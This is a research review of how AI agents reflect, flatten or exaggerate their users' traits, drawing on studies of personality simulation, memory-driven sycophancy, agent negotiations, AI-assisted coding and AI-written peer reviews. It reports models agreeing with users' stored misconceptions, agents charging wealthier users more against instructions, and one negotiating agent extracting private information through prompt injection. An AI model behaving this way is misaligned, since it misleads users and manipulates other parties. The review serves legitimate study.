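*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a role-played dispute between the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each played characters with personality traits sampled from real people. In all three models, more agreeable characters got significantly worse results. In 248 dialogues between humans, no personality trait significantly predicted the result. The human sample may have been too small to detect an effect, but the models' behaviour followed their assigned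 traits more closely than people's behaviour follows their personality.

Agents can exaggerate a trait even when their answers vary less overall than people's do. Figures from the revised study by Park and colleagues show this. The first two rows of the table come from that study, and the third row is their product. This product is roughly how far answers move, in standard deviations of the people's answers, when ideology changes by one standard deviation.

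| Measure | Demographic profile | Interview and survey | The people themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Change in answers with ideology | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Simulations given only a demographic profile varied 30% less than the people did, yet simulated liberals and conservatives were about one and a half times as far apart as real ones. (The second figure is approximate because it multiplies averages over many questions.) Simulated people who shared a label were therefore more alike than real ones. If a conservative supports gun control, an agent based only on her profile would lose that opinion and exaggerate the ones she shares with other conservatives.

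Adding interviews and surveys, which gave the simulation more information about the person, removed about half of the excess. Simulations based on the self-written paragraph agreed more with a purely demographic prediction than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points, whereas those based on the interview and survey agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points. This is a reason to give a personal agent twenty of one's real decisions rather than a paragraph describing one's character.

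### Agreeing with whatever the user seems to think

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. People can easily mistake it for fidelity, because an agent that knows its user well will also agree with her often. The two differ when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on her opinion, or when she would have changed her mind.

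An agent with memory can agree with opinions from old conversations as well as the current one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a belief the user has since dropped may therefore affect an answer even if the current question doesn't mention it. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing with a stored belief, validating the user's self-image and deferring to expertise the user has claimed.

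For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, averaging 90 queries per student. They gave models accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and checked whether the replies found any fault with the writer. Adding a memory profile of a student made replies 45% more agreeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1's replies did not change significantly.

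Some of this does not depend on information about the user. Invented conversations that contained no information about the student also made Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable and Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable. Political explanations, by contrast, moved towards a student's own views only if the model had inferred those views from the conversations, which is closer to what one would expect of personalisation.

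*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects, from tests of commercial memory systems that store conversations as short notes. A simulated user expressed a misconception in one conversation, and the model later answered a question where that misconception was relevant. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

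On moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% when the model could read the entire earlier conversation. With notes from a memory system, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2's rates were much lower, rising from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The main cause seems to be how the notes are made. Suppose a user remarks that suppliers don't mind late payment, and the assistant explains that small firms often do. A system that extracts facts about the user may store only "believes suppliers don't mind late payment". With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the simulated assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user explicitly accepted the criticism. Storing the assistant's replies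 too, or a summary of the whole conversation, reduced sycophancy without making factual recall worse.

The size of the effect should be treated with caution for two reasons. Language models wrote the conversations, and each was built around a mistake, which is not typical of a user's history. A model that reads a note about someone's moral views just before a moral question may also assume that it should apply them, and for an agent acting in that person's name, this would sometimes be correct. In the same experiments, models given notes of correct beliefs corrected 72 to 87% of the moral answers they had first got wrong, so memory makes answers follow the user whether the user is right or wrong.

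On questions of fact, b should be 0 because every user should get the same answer, but memory raises it. Whether this is amplification in the strict sense depends on how firmly the user held the belief, which can't be measured with simulated users. It would be amplification if she made the remark about late payment once, half seriously, and her agent then treated it as policy. A flattering agent, by contrast, tells everyone they behaved well, which shifts all users in the same direction and narrows the difference between those who are strict with themselves and those who are not.

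So the evidence an agent should use depends on the question it is answering. It should take into account the user's belief that suppliers exaggerate their difficulties when predicting how she will reply to the late supplier, but it should check the shipping records to find out whether this supplier is exaggerating.

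## Do agents carry over or enlarge the differences between their users?

Digital twins mostly gave more similar answers than the people they represented. If agents built on a few models come to do much of the world's trading, prices and terms might converge in the same way. Economists sometimes model a market as if everyone in it were one typical decision-maker, and Imas and colleagues describe a world of AI agents that fits this simplification as one possible outcome. In that world, bold and timid hagglers would delegate to the same software and get much the same deal.

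*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), which compared people with simulated customers who used a shopping assistant, provides some support for this. Duplicates made up 45% of the simulated customers' selections and 23% of the people's. But in a negotiation over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, so even a small difference between two agents could produce a lopsided deal.

### Bargaining over a used car

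Imas and colleagues tested the prediction by having participants write instructions for agents that would bargain over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal at any price in between gave them $4,000 to divide. At $19,000, for example, the buyer would gain $3,000 and the seller $1,000. Without a deal, neither would gain anything.

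Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for a buyer and another for a seller, after seeing good and bad examples. The bad ones set rigid limits, such as a maximum price, while the good ones explained the goal and a strategy for reaching it. Participants could run as many test negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was one-thousandth of their agents' average gain across the two roles, so gains of $3,000 as buyer and $1,500 as seller earned $2.25. All participants had the same facts, model and goal.

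The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Meeting several opponents makes it possible to separate the author's influence from luck. If y is the seller's gain when person i's selling agent meets person j's buying agent, then

y = m + sᵢ − tⱼ + noise

m is the average gain, sᵢ is how much better than average person i's selling instructions do, and tⱼ is the same measure for person j's buying instructions. Suppose Ann's selling agent gains $3,000 against one buyer and $2,200 against another, while Ben's gains $1,800 and $1,000 against the same two. Ann's agent is $1,200 ahead both times, which suggests that her instructions caused the lead. If the results differed only because models generate text partly at random, such leads would disappear against new opponents.

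Differences between users persisted when agents bargained over a car for them. Imas and colleagues found that a statistical representation of the prompts' text explained 63% of the variation in results. The measured characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained 16.9%, although the agents had no information about them. The 63% may be somewhat high, because such representations contain many numbers and can fit chance patterns in a sample. Results also varied at least as much as when people bargained over the same car themselves, though Imas and colleagues write only that agents led to "if anything" greater dispersion. The evidence against convergence therefore looks solid, but the evidence that delegation widened the spread looks weaker.

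### Machine fluency

If everyone wanted the same thing, their goals can't explain why some did better. Imas and colleagues attribute much of the difference to "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective. Suppose two buyers both want to pay as little as possible. One writes "never pay more than $19,000", so her agent walks away from a deal at $19,500 that would have saved her $2,500. The other gives the agent instructions it can use to pursue that goal, explaining that any price below the dealer's is better than no deal and that it should start low and concede slowly.

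They also warn of "specification hazard." When a user's instructions are incomplete, the result depends on how those instructions combine with the objective that training gave the agent, and the user can't inspect that objective. Nor can the user make up for the gaps by paying the agent a commission, as an employer can with a salesman.

The assumption that everyone had the same goal may not hold, though. The bonus was at most $4, so someone who hates haggling might write a mild playbook because a ruthless one would embarrass her, even with the agent doing the haggling. Her poor result would look like low machine fluency, even though the agent had faithfully reproduced her manner.

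### Did the agents amplify anyone?

To measure amplification (a slope b above 1), researchers would need to know how each person bargains without an agent. The people who bargained for themselves were probably a different group, because they each took one role, while the people who wrote playbooks wrote for both. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, also reports 299 participants with agents and 304 without. If the groups were separate, researchers can't compare an agent with the person who instructed it, who might bargain well but write weak prompts. The experiment shows that results depend on who wrote the instructions, but it can't show that agents amplified each person's way of bargaining.

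It is still possible to compare kinds of people, since both groups included men and women. A slope between the sexes would be

b = (gap between men's and women's agents) / (gap between men and women bargaining in person)

In a talk in January 2026, Imas reported that the gender gap ran in opposite directions in the two settings, so this b is negative. Agents that amplified their users' bargaining would have widened the gap in its original direction. Matz and colleagues call it "decoupling" when an agent's choices become less reflective of the person it acts for, and the gender result looks like an example. Presumably writing a playbook takes different abilities from holding out for a price against another person.

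Even if the results really do vary more when agents bargain, differences between individual users might have little to do with it. When people bargained themselves, the most common result was an even split, according to notes on the same talk by Imas and colleagues. A norm of fairness leads very different people to the same price. Agents told to gain as much as possible have less reason to stop at half, so their results could vary more even if the agents were somewhat more alike than their users.

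### A market among colleagues

In Project Deal, a market in which Claude traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, the users' instructions seemed to matter much less. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but participants exchanged goods based on only one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller's agent used Opus and $38 when it used Haiku.

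To find out whether instructions mattered, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining, such as one who wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The intervals in the table are approximate, calculated from Anthropic's reported p-values.

| Comparison | Change in price | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has Opus, not Haiku | +$2.68 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
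| Buyer has Opus, not Haiku | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Seller asked for aggression (allowing for asking price) | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to $2.70 |
| Buyer asked for aggression | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to $4.50 |

The experiment found clear evidence that the model matters. The average item sold for about $20, so a better model was worth roughly 13% of the price to a seller. Asking for aggression had no statistically significant effect on the price or on the chance of a sale, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. Aggressive buyers may have saved as much as $3.30 per item, which is more than the estimated benefit of the better model, or they may have paid more.

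Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more for the items they sold. Nearly all of this came from the prices they had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. So users' valuations affected sale prices, but asking the agent to bargain hard apparently did not. Some of these sellers may have owned better things, and ruling that out would require comparing owners of the same item who valued it differently.

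A user's manner could carry over into an agent's wording. One participant, Rowan, asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent described itself staring wistfully into the sunset while haggling over that same folding bike. There is no sign that the style changed what anyone paid.

Participants ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. Participants also rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. With only 28 people, the study could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. Still, the disadvantage of being represented by Haiku, though clear in the prices, was hard for participants to see even when they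 could compare the results.

### Warm and dominant instructions

A larger contest compared many more sets of instructions. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe an international competition in which 278 people designed 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent met every other one twice in each kind of negotiation, over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored the instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and attentive to the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own). The researchers then estimated

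result = β₀ + β₁ · warmth + β₂ · dominance + error

so that β₁ measures how results change with warmth among agents that are equally dominant.

Across all negotiations, warm agents reached more deals, earned more for themselves and left a better impression on the other side. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, dominant agents earned more, and warm agents earned less in those over rental contracts and jobs. For example, if a warm agent closed 90% of its negotiations with an average of 48 points per deal, and a dominant one closed 75% with an average of 54, the warm agent would average 43.2 points overall and the dominant one 40.5, because failed negotiations earn nothing.

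Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants had assumed a ruthless agent would win. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

Nobody assigned people to write warm or dominant instructions, so these are correlations. People who think of telling an agent to be considerate may also think of other useful things to tell it. Some successful tactics had no connection with either trait. The overall winner had its agent reason through goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before each offer. Another agent did well at claiming value through prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to make the other agent reveal private information. This fits machine fluency, a skill people may have or lack regardless of how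 they bargain in person, much better than it fits the idea that an agent reproduces how its author haggles.

An agent might exaggerate its user's manner even when the user has described it accurately. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) argues that agents can hold a given level of warmth or dominance throughout a negotiation, while people shift with tiredness, emotion and the other side's behaviour. Someone who describes herself as firm may give way when the other person gets upset, but her agent would stay firm. If most people soften in this way, their agents will differ from one another more than they do. This is a conjecture based on the paper's argument. The paper proposes using such agents to study negotiation and does not compare them with particular users.

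### Why do the experiments disagree?

Anthropic acknowledges that its result is "somewhat in tension" with the used-car experiment. Part of the tension arises because the two teams measured different things. The 63% in the car experiment covers everything in the written instructions, including strategy, limits and mistakes. Project Deal tested only whether the user had asked for aggression. The instructions as a whole could matter a great deal even if that one request had no effect.

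The instructions also differed in depth. Participants in the car experiment wrote and tested whole playbooks, and those in the MIT competition had five days to refine their final prompts. In Project Deal, each person talked to Claude for less than ten minutes, and Anthropic then drew on the answers to set up a prompt. A person's wish for hard bargaining may have added little more than a line to that prompt.

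Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* that a user's input matters. They ran 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games, using GPT-5.6 Terra to simulate the user. For comparison, some agents had no user to consult and received only a fixed description of the user's preferences.

| The user's part in the negotiation | Change in payout |
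|---|---|
| Advises throughout | +13.7% |
| Gives advice only at the start | +7.0% |
| Sends only messages such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |

Having a user present made no difference unless the user had something to contribute, and a conversation at the start gave about half the benefit. These results support depth as an explanation, with some reservations. A user who advised throughout had an average effect of 35.8% in one price negotiation but only 1.4% in the sale of a used car, and no clear effect in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average effect across games was too small to distinguish from zero. A single model played every user, so Pan and colleagues show that advice can change results, but not how much advice from real users would differ.

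Incentives may have contributed too. People in the car experiment earned money according to their agents' gains, and the MIT competition offered prizes. Project Deal's participants were trading with colleagues, and one told Claude that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Hard bargaining was probably also less effective in Project Deal, because over 500 items were on offer and a buyer's agent facing a stubborn seller could often look elsewhere. In the car experiment, the agent had to reach a deal with that seller or gain nothing. No experiment has varied the incentives while keeping the rest the same, so it is hard to say how much they matter.

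Project Deal's small sample can explain why it found no clear effect of aggression, but perhaps not why models mattered more. In Anthropic's more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But Anthropic supplied these instructions, so they may have varied less than those hundreds of people would write for themselves.

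Project Swap also tested how well the agents predicted their users' preferences. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, and less because they traded badly. A short chat apparently conveys a little of a person's taste, and probably not much about how they bargain.

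The remaining explanation is that the experiments varied different things. The share of variation that comes from instructions is

share = V(instructions) / (V(instructions) + V(models) + V(noise))

where V is the variance that each source adds. When everyone uses the same model, V(models) is 0. If instructions add 63 and noise 37, the share is 63%. Now suppose people use different models, and this adds another 60. The share falls to 63/160, or 39%, although the instructions matter exactly as much in dollars as before. An experiment with one model is therefore bound to make the author look more important than a market with several would.

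Imas and colleagues also report that better models made little difference to their results, which seems to contradict Project Deal more directly. But upgrading every agent is different from upgrading one side, because much of the advantage may cancel out when both sides get the better model. In Project Deal, the average price was $18.63 when both sides had Opus and $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer.

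The model matters most when one side has little to bargain with. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent held a sum of money and another tried to persuade it to hand some over. Across 1,049 games between fifteen agents, the holder's identity explained about half the variance in outcomes and the requester's about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Outcomes were equivalent when the requester's appeal was rewritten. The holder had instructions to keep the money, so part of its influence may reflect how strictly each model follows that instruction. These requesters also had much less leverage than a buyer who can go to a dealer instead.

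The strongest of these explanations seems to be that the experiments varied and measured different things, which would produce a disagreement even if every result were exact. The depth of instructions probably matters too. Imas and colleagues expect the spread between users' agents to shrink as developers train models specifically to negotiate, since such models should respond more to users' main aims and less to their phrasing. They also expect the spread to grow if users want very different things, which the car experiment deliberately ruled out.

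### When some people have better agents

If the model matters this much, unequal access to models can create differences between people that did not exist before. *Agentic Inequality* (Hammond, 2025) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a better one and being able to run more of them. Hammond argues that agents could widen existing divides or narrow them, and that they differ from earlier technology partly because one person's agents compete directly with another's. Unlike a faster computer, which seldom makes anyone else's computer worse, a better bargaining agent takes money from the other side.

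Project Deal and other work suggest that an agent's quality affects the deals its user gets. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) modelled a market where consumers and merchants both use agents, and Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports that those agents differed greatly in negotiating skill. The difference on each deal may be small, but it adds up over many deals. At Project Deal's rate of $2.45 per purchase, a household that buys 200 items a year through a weaker agent would lose $490, and would probably not notice. Companies that buy at scale have more to gain from a good agent, and MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals.

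Even if everyone had access to the best model, users would still differ in machine fluency and in how much time they have to advise an agent while it works. Pan and colleagues found a benefit from advice throughout a negotiation, which would go mostly to users with the time and attention to give it.

Agents can also treat users differently when they make the same request. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for users whose emails and profiles they could read. Eight of the agents systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made identical requests. This may sometimes be a fair guess, since wealthier people often pay for a better seat. But some agents still acted on the user's apparent wealth when told to find the cheapest option. If two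 users both want the cheapest flight, their wealth should not affect the choice, so here the agent creates a difference instead of carrying one over.

Privacy settings that blocked financial details largely removed the gap. Blocking other attributes did not, and for insurance it widened the gap by up to 40%, as agents relied on the remaining clues. With flights, the cost falls on wealthier users, who can best afford it. With insurance and graduate programmes, poorer users may lose out if their agents pass over a better option that they would have stretched their budgets to buy.

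## Does delegated work keep the user's standard of quality?

Unlike a negotiation, most delegated work doesn't end in a price that shows which agent did better. Someone has to read the report or the code and decide whether it is good enough, and people differ in what they accept. A popular claim is that AI magnifies those differences. Google Cloud (2025), for example, announced a survey of software developers with the line "AI doesn't fix a team; it amplifies what's already there".

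The claim combines three ideas that need separate evidence: that skilled users gain more from AI than unskilled ones, that careless users produce more careless work, and that an agent follows whatever conventions it finds, good or bad. These ideas don't all imply the same slope b. If skilled users gain more, the gap between users widens and b is above 1. An agent that only copies conventions has b = 1, and if it produces more bad work than before, that is because it produces more work overall.

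### What DORA measured

The survey came from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has studied software teams for over a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, collected in June and July 2025. It measures AI adoption by asking how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. The outcomes are mostly people's own ratings of themselves, their teams and their code.

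People with higher AI adoption reported being more effective, having better code and delivering changes faster. They also reported that more of their releases needed urgent repair or led to unplanned work. The differences were small. DORA's chart of them runs only to 0.2 standard deviations, and DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvement was real but not huge.

Averages like these cannot show amplification, which requires AI to make more difference to some teams than to others. DORA therefore tested 15 practices to see whether adoption went with better outcomes where the practice was stronger. In its simplest form, a test of this kind fits

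outcome = β₀ + β₁·AI + β₂·practice + β₃·AI·practice + error

The effect of good practice is β₂ + β₃·AI, so if β₃ is positive, the gap between well-run and badly run teams grows as they use more AI.

Suppose a well-run team has a practice score of 1 and a badly run team has a score of −1, and AI is 1 if the team uses it and 0 if not. With β₀ = 50, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 1, AI raises the well-run team from 53 to 56 and the badly run team from 47 to 48. The gap widens from 6 to 8, though both teams improve. AI would make the badly run team worse only if β₃ were larger than β₁. People who call AI an amplifier often mean the stronger claim that it makes badly run teams worse.

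Seven of the 15 practices showed the pattern. For example, AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in team performance where developers often used their tools to undo changes, and with a larger gain in product performance where teams worked in small batches. Small batches slightly reduced the gain in individual effectiveness, perhaps because people feel most effective when they generate a lot of code. For teams with no clear policy on AI or with disorderly internal data, DORA labels the benefit to organisational performance "unsubstantiated", which does not mean that AI harmed it. Even developers who rarely saved their changes to the shared record had a medium-sized gain in effectiveness. These results support the idea that well-run teams gain more from AI, but they are much weaker evidence that AI makes struggling teams worse.

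None of this establishes causation. DORA says in a footnote that its estimates are comparisons between people and that calling them effects requires many assumptions, although the main text often refers to AI's "impact". A well-managed company may both encourage AI use and do well for other reasons. The adoption measure also includes trust. People will trust AI more if it happens to work well for them, so effectiveness could be raising "adoption" rather than adoption raising effectiveness.

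Self-assessment is also unreliable here. DORA cites an experiment by the evaluation group METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. 61% of DORA's respondents never used AI in agent mode, so the survey is mainly about chatbots and code completion. The pattern may not be stable, since AI adoption was associated with slower delivery in DORA's 2024 survey but with faster delivery a year later. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives companies a framework for discussing costs and returns but does not test whether AI has an amplifying effect.

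### How can novices gain most?

Some research suggests instead that AI may narrow differences in skill. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites two papers, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, which found that novices' productivity rose more than experts'. The second paper is based on three field experiments with software developers, which support causal claims better than a survey would.

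Both findings can be right, because getting help within a task is different from being able to choose tasks and check the results. As an invented example, suppose that checking a draft is easier than writing one but still takes knowledge, so an expert notices and repairs 80% of an AI's bad drafts and a novice only 10%. The table shows the number of correct results out of 100.

| Kind of task | Novice alone | Expert alone | AI draft | Novice with AI | Expert with AI |
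|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 90 | 90 | 91 | 98 |
| Hard | 40 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 90 |

On routine tasks, the novice gains 31 and the expert 8, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 to 7. On hard tasks, the novice gains 15 and the expert 30, and the gap grows from 20 to 35. The people and their habits are the same in both rows, but the AI is right unaided less often on hard tasks, so more depends on the person checking it.

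An experiment in which everyone does the same routine work would find that novices gain most, while a survey of people who pick their own projects and approve their own results could find that experts do. As models improve, more tasks should move from the second row to the first, which would tend to narrow the gap between novices and experts unless people respond by delegating harder tasks.

### What goes wrong for fluent users

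Potts and Sudhof studied skill with AI, which is separate from experience in an occupation. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations by anonymous people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their transcripts. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, or 26,958 in total, with models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini. For most analyses they excluded conversations that used a viral recipe for image prompts and what looks like traffic from a gaming chat, which left 20,969.

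Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation as high, moderate, low or minimal, after checking for 17 behaviours that suggest skill, such as refining a request over several rounds, and 7 that suggest a lack of it, such as passively accepting an answer. Three other models separately flagged signs of trouble, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, used the flags to classify failures. A failure is visible if the user gives some sign of it, such as objecting, and invisible if the conversation seems to end well but the answer was wrong or missed the point. Potts and Sudhof use the term "silent mismatch" for cases where the model competently answers a question the user didn't ask and neither side notices.

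| Measure | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Failures that were invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Failures that were mixed (the remainder) | 19% | 2% |

Fluent users fail more often, and the main reason seems to be that they attempt harder tasks. But fluency predicted success in a statistical model that held complexity, length and subject area constant. When something went wrong, fluent users were also more likely to get part of what they wanted, while minimal-fluency users tended to leave.

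The 22% and 86% are shares of very different totals, so the contrast between them is smaller than it looks. About 14% of all fluent conversations contained a wholly invisible failure, compared with about 21% of minimal-fluency ones. If mixed failures are included, the figures are 26% and 21%. Fluent users notice a much larger share of failures, but on their harder tasks they miss something at least as often as minimal-fluency users do.

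The scoring also creates part of the link between fluency and visible failure, because pushing back on an answer both raises a user's fluency rating and makes the failure visible. Each rating describes one conversation rather than the user, so someone who argues with the model about her tax return and then accepts its soup recipe would count once as fluent and once as a novice. Nobody measured what users knew about the subject, so a nurse who corrects a medical answer may be rated fluent because of her medical knowledge rather than her skill with AI.

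Still, the study supports a modest version of the claim about careless users, that people who accept answers passively miss errors even on simple tasks. Of the high-fluency conversations, 93% were collaborative, with the user steering as the work went along, compared with under 1% of the minimal-fluency ones. Passive acceptance matters more with agents than with chatbots, because an agent that works alone for an hour removes most of those chances to steer. A fluent user then has to put her corrections into the brief, as with machine fluency in bargaining, or into her check of the finished work.

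### Do coding agents copy what they find?

Software is a good place to look for inherited standards because a project's files show its conventions. In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), Viktor Farcic argues that an agent asked to add a feature reads how the project already does things and produces more of the same. The example is flaky tests, automatic checks that can pass or fail on identical code. Developers learn to ignore them and so miss real faults. An agent that finds a folder full of flaky tests may treat them as the project's normal style and write more like them.

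The mechanism is plausible because the harness puts parts of the existing code into the prompt, where they work like the sample emails in a personal writing assistant. But Farcic reports a practitioner's impression, without measurements, and samples of prose moved models only part of the way towards the writers' own style. In DORA's survey, AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in code quality where the tools had access to internal company information. Those tools might have picked up the company's conventions, or just facts such as what a database column means.

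A direct test would give an agent the same task in two projects. Suppose developers wrote tests for 80% of their functions in one project and 20% in the other. If the agent also tests 80% and 20% of its new functions, it copies each project's standard. If it tests 70% and 40%, its rates differ by 30 points where the projects' differ by 60, so b is 0.5. The agent then behaves as if it weighted the project's rate and a default of 60% equally. It would raise the standard of the sloppy project and lower that of the careful one. The careful team would have more reason to write its conventions in an instruction file than to trust the agent to infer them.

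The popular claim tends to leave out the possibility that a model's default is better than a weak team's habits, in which case following the team's conventions less faithfully would be an advantage.

### When there is more to review

Even if an agent's code is as good as its user's, more of it can lower the quality of what a team releases. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* cites the company's own data on over 10,000 developers, in which the use of AI assistants was associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests, while organisation-wide delivery measures stayed flat. That is 64% more pull requests per completed task (1.98 / 1.21). Some of this increase may reflect good practice, if developers were splitting their work into smaller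 pieces. But if reviewers have the same hours as before, they can spend only about half as long on each pull request.

Suppose reviewers used to get 100 changes a month, 10 of them faulty, and caught 8 of the faulty ones, so 2 got through. Now they get 198 changes a month, still with one in ten faulty, but they are hurrying and catch only 60% of the faults. About 8 get through, and the fault rate in released changes doubles from 2% to 4%, although the code reaching the reviewers is no worse. The increase comes from a shortage of reviewers' attention and could happen even on a team of excellent developers, though it would look like amplified carelessness.

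The problem seems to have shifted during 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes data from CircleCI, a company whose software automatically builds and tests code changes. Early in the year, teams were struggling with oversized changes and broken builds. By August, data from over 22 million automated runs showed that the success rate on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing breakages sooner, yet most teams were delivering no faster. Activity on changes still in progress had risen by 40% since the first quarter, but reviewing and integrating those changes had not become correspondingly easier.

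CircleCI sells tools for this problem, so it has an interest in drawing attention to it, and automated tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. Still, teams ran more checks per change and their results recovered, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the amplifier claim, that more generated code simply means more broken software.

Often someone other than the person who delegated the work has to check it. People have begun to use the word "workslop" for material that looks finished but leaves a colleague to find out what is wrong with it. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week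 fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI.

Developers may be passing flawed work up to leaders, who then have to deal with it, but leaders may also be running agents of their own, or seeing problems from many teams while developers see only their own team's. The fall in reported savings is just as ambiguous, since people may have stopped counting savings they now take for granted. Measuring how much work people push onto colleagues would require tracking particular pieces of work from the person who delegated them to the person who fixed them.

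Someone who uses an agent can keep her standard of quality in one sense and lower it in another. She might still reject any bad work she sees, but see less of it because she now relies on the next person to check.

### Judging other people's work

People also delegate peer review, where the job is to apply standards. Reviewers, who are researchers in the same field, score each submitted paper and explain its strengths and weaknesses. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. They report that the rules forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI and that senior colleagues could see who had written each one, so reviewers had good reason to be careful. The detector Pangram still classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as machine-written.

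Among about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as fully human and one as fully machine-written, the machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. Comparing reviews of the same papers rules out the possibility that AI reviews scored higher because they went to better papers. The gap is 0.3 points, although the abstract describes it as "a full point". If the same gap held across the conference, where 21% of reviews were machine-written, it would raise the average score by only about 0.06.

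The differences in what reviewers paid attention to were much larger. GPT-4o labelled the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. Machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to mention scalability (whether a method still works on bigger problems). Clarity appeared as a strength in 17% of human reviews and roughly 12 or 13% of machine-written ones, since the paper describes the gap in two ways. By the same arithmetic as for scores, comments on reproducibility would become about 29% more common across the conference, so the criteria would shift noticeably while the average score hardly moved.

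More attention to reproducibility may be an improvement, since many scientists think reviewers neglect it. The loss of attention to clarity is harder to defend. A paper is unclear if people struggle to follow it, and a reviewer who has delegated the reading doesn't experience that difficulty. A model may also easily process prose that a tired human reader would find hard to follow. Abdulhai and colleagues did not test either explanation.

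The study compares reviews of the same paper by different people. Those who hand over their reviews may already be more lenient or less interested, and some of them probably chose the score themselves and had a model write only the justification. The study therefore cannot show whether the model kept to these reviewers' standards, because there is no record of what they would have written on their own. Testing that would take an experiment in which the same people review some papers alone and others, chosen at random, with a model. If each reviewer handled enough papers, the experiment would also show whether strict and lenient reviewers still differ as much when a model writes for them.

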